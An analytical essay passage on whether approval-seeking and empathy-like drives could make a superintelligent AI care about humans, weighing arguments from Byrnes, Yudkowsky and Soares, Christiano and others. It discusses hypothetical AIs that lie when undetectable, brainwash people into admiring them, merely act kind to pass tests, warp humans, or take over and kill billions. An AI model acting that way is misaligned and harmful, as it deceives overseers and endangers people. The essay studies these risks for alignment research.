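Engineers would have more control than evolution did, because they could build detectors for human faces and speech and choose whose approval the AI wants. Byrnes's gut feeling is that the AI should care about people specifically, and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He adds that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. But better treatment usually does require some sacrifice, so the AI would have to decide whether to follow how people vote or what they buy.

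Sutskever's target would protect hens regardless of what people wanted, but it could also lead an AI to give other creatures too much weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that counts all life forms almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

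### Would approval restrain a very powerful AI?

Byrnes went back and forth on whether the decency that comes from wanting approval depends on some risk of getting caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. It could also lie without feeling ashamed. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so it would never picture being caught. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people with similar amounts of power, who can catch and shame one another.

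The optimist replies that people also want to live up to their self-image. Someone can care how she would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and she can't brainwash a cartoon character into liking her. The pessimist agrees that this works in the short term, but says that pride can't last without contact with real people, because people start to behave badly or strangely in isolation or with unchecked power. As a counterexample, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble.

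The optimist then points out that Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying someone with an opinion he believes is right. So pride in being honest seems to influence him more than fear of exposure does. The difference matters because an AI that only feared exposure would wait until it had a plan that was certain to work.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically. In his example, someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine by copying friends who admire that knowledge, or by loving wine first and then coming to admire others who share the enthusiasm. An AI that learned honesty by copying people it admired would probably learn to seem honest, since that earns approval. Byrnes has more hope for an AI that innately dislikes confusion and comes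 to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He thinks his own scrupulousness developed this way.

Byrnes gives two further reasons for doubt. First, an AI that wanted universal bliss but also wanted to follow social norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted universal bliss. The optimist expects an AI with foresight to notice this and object. Second, if an AI keeps learning from human feedback, it will eventually meet situations in which people's judgements no longer match what they intended. If it stops learning from feedback, its old values may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes expects even his favourite plan to fail, although he thinks the alternatives are worse.

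The shared-pool experiments support part of the optimist's case, because most players limited what they took for the sake of strangers who could never reward or shame them. But the players gave up very little money, and none of them had power over anyone they would meet.

### Where humans and AIs differ

People with similar drives usually treat one another tolerably well, but they also share much else that an AI might lack. They belong to one species, grow up among other people, have roughly equal power, and were shaped by evolution, which differs greatly from AI training.

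In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe empathy as a by-product of having similar brains. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Simulating other people's feelings led them to feel something similar themselves, which is why people wince when they see a rock fall on someone's toe. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about human pain from scratch. If this is right, the shortcut behind Sutskever's hope exists only between similar minds. Language models learn by imitating people, which might give them something equivalent, but predicting how a person will feel doesn't require sharing the feeling.

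Yudkowsky and Soares also think culture had its effects only because of the kind of brains it acted on. They credit Christian universalism with helping to end slavery, but doubt that developers could make an AI kind by raising it like a child. Byrnes largely agrees. Identical twins have very similar personalities even when raised by different families in the same country, though he thinks a twin of Nelson Mandela raised among the Yanomami people of the Amazon would have had quite different goals. He concludes that upbringing matters but couldn't make up for a bad enough reward function.

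Power may be the most important difference between humans and an AI. People support norms that protect the weak partly because they could become ill or poor themselves, and an AI might never face that risk. Most parents love their babies despite having almost complete power over them. But parental care is the one drive that evolved specifically for helpless dependants, so it is weak evidence of how any other drive would work under such inequality. This gives engineers a reason to study parental care in particular.

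The closest human parallel to a superintelligence's relationship with people is probably people's relationship with farm animals, which belong to other species and have nothing to bargain with. The parallel is worrying but inexact, because people might be able to design an AI to protect them, and farm animals had no such influence over humans.

AI training also differs from evolution in that engineers could try to make an AI kind, which nobody did for humans. But training can continue as an AI becomes more capable, while evolution shaped human motives when humans were much less clever and has had little time to remove kindness since. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, still thinks there is a compelling argument that enough training will eventually remove kindness if it becomes a serious handicap in training.

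The two sides also disagree about what the differences among people imply. Yudkowsky and Soares regard them as a bad sign, because an engineer needs the same result every time. Defenders of Turner and Pope's approach regard them as a good sign, because picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes little selection, and engineers could apply much more. Such selection works only if the engineers can recognise kindness. Suppose one candidate AI in 1,000 is truly kind, and a test passes it but also passes 5% of the others, which merely act kind. Only one of the roughly 51 candidates that pass will be truly kind.

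### Would slight kindness be enough?

Even if most people care very little about weaker beings, an AI might not need to care much more than that to leave Earth its sunlight. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that used the rest of the solar system would give up almost nothing.

Christiano argued in an online exchange with Soares that AIs are quite likely to care at least slightly about what weaker beings want. He estimates that people spend far more than a millionth of their resources protecting what weaker beings want. Having seen one intelligent species with that much kindness, he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have a million times less. Selection pressure against so small a concern is weak, and training an AI to please people could produce it at least as easily as evolution did. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions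 at about 50%.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cares a little about people would be no easier to build than one that cares a lot. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, he compares it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people like having them around. He agrees that an AI with the same attitude to people would not kill them, but says nobody knows how to build one.

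Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there are many ways to care a little, and that people would hate most of them. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one hypothetical AI grants every wish within a small budget until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another preserves people but edits them to suit its tastes, much as conservationists might remove agonizing parasites from nature. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares adds that human niceness depends on many details, which would probably differ in a very different mind.

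Christiano answered that decent people who want to help someone will try something else if they learn that the person hates their plan. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to recognize that people don't want to die. This is a good answer to the worst examples, though it helps less when people ask for something that will slowly ruin them. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive but warp them.

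Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a different objection. He thinks the concept of kindness towards existing weak beings may stop making sense to a mind as it becomes wiser and more powerful. A superintelligence might decide that possible beings matter as much as existing ones, or that an improved version of humanity deserves its kindness more. He compared this to how people stopped caring about gods once the concept no longer made sense to them. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings even after long reflection. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought most people would still want to keep alive anyone who wished to live.

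The history of the moral circle weakens Habryka's analogy. Gods lost their place in the circle mainly because people stopped believing in them, and an AI is unlikely to stop believing that humans exist. It might still conclude that human wishes are too confused to count as wishes, which is closer to Habryka's point. New College is a better parallel, since its fellows know exactly what their dead founder, William of Wykeham, wanted and mostly don't do it.

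In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, but he rejects the near-certainty he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks developers could aim for a superintelligence that is humble, cautious and multilateral. Such an AI might do less harm if its care were slightly wrong, because it would be slower to act on its own judgement. But it would also have to stay humble once it had great power, and there are few examples of people doing that.

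### Possible, likely or reliable

The human record is clear evidence that social drives can lead to care for strangers and other species. A single person who gave a kidney to a stranger would be enough to show that human drives and learning can together produce care for strangers. Moral circle expansion shows that this care can sometimes extend to beings that ancestral humans never helped. The record doesn't show that anyone can reproduce the mechanism in a machine, but engineers can study it in humans.

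It is much less certain whether AI with similar drives is likely to care about people. Soares summarised one version of Christiano's reasoning as starting from a chance of about 50%, because the only such species anyone has observed turned out somewhat kind. On that reasoning, arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower the chance to 10%, but not to 0.1%. A single case can be enough reason not to call something nearly impossible, but it cannot settle whether the chance is 10% or 60%. The whole historical record comes from that one species, so studying more societies and centuries adds little to the sample. The record is more useful for identifying what human care depended on, such as safety, binding rules and other people's approval. An AI might lack any of these.

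Reliable care would have to persist in nearly every system and situation, including ones that no tester had foreseen. The human evidence on this is mostly discouraging. Some people owned slaves while others with much the same drives campaigned against slavery, and concern for strangers has often weakened when it became expensive or frightening. Even a small failure rate would compound. If each AI designed its successor and had a 99% chance of passing on its care intact, the chance that the care would survive 100 generations would be about 37%. Engineers might do much better than evolution, but to show that they had, they would need to test AI systems that could profit from harming people and had no reason to expect that anyone would find out.
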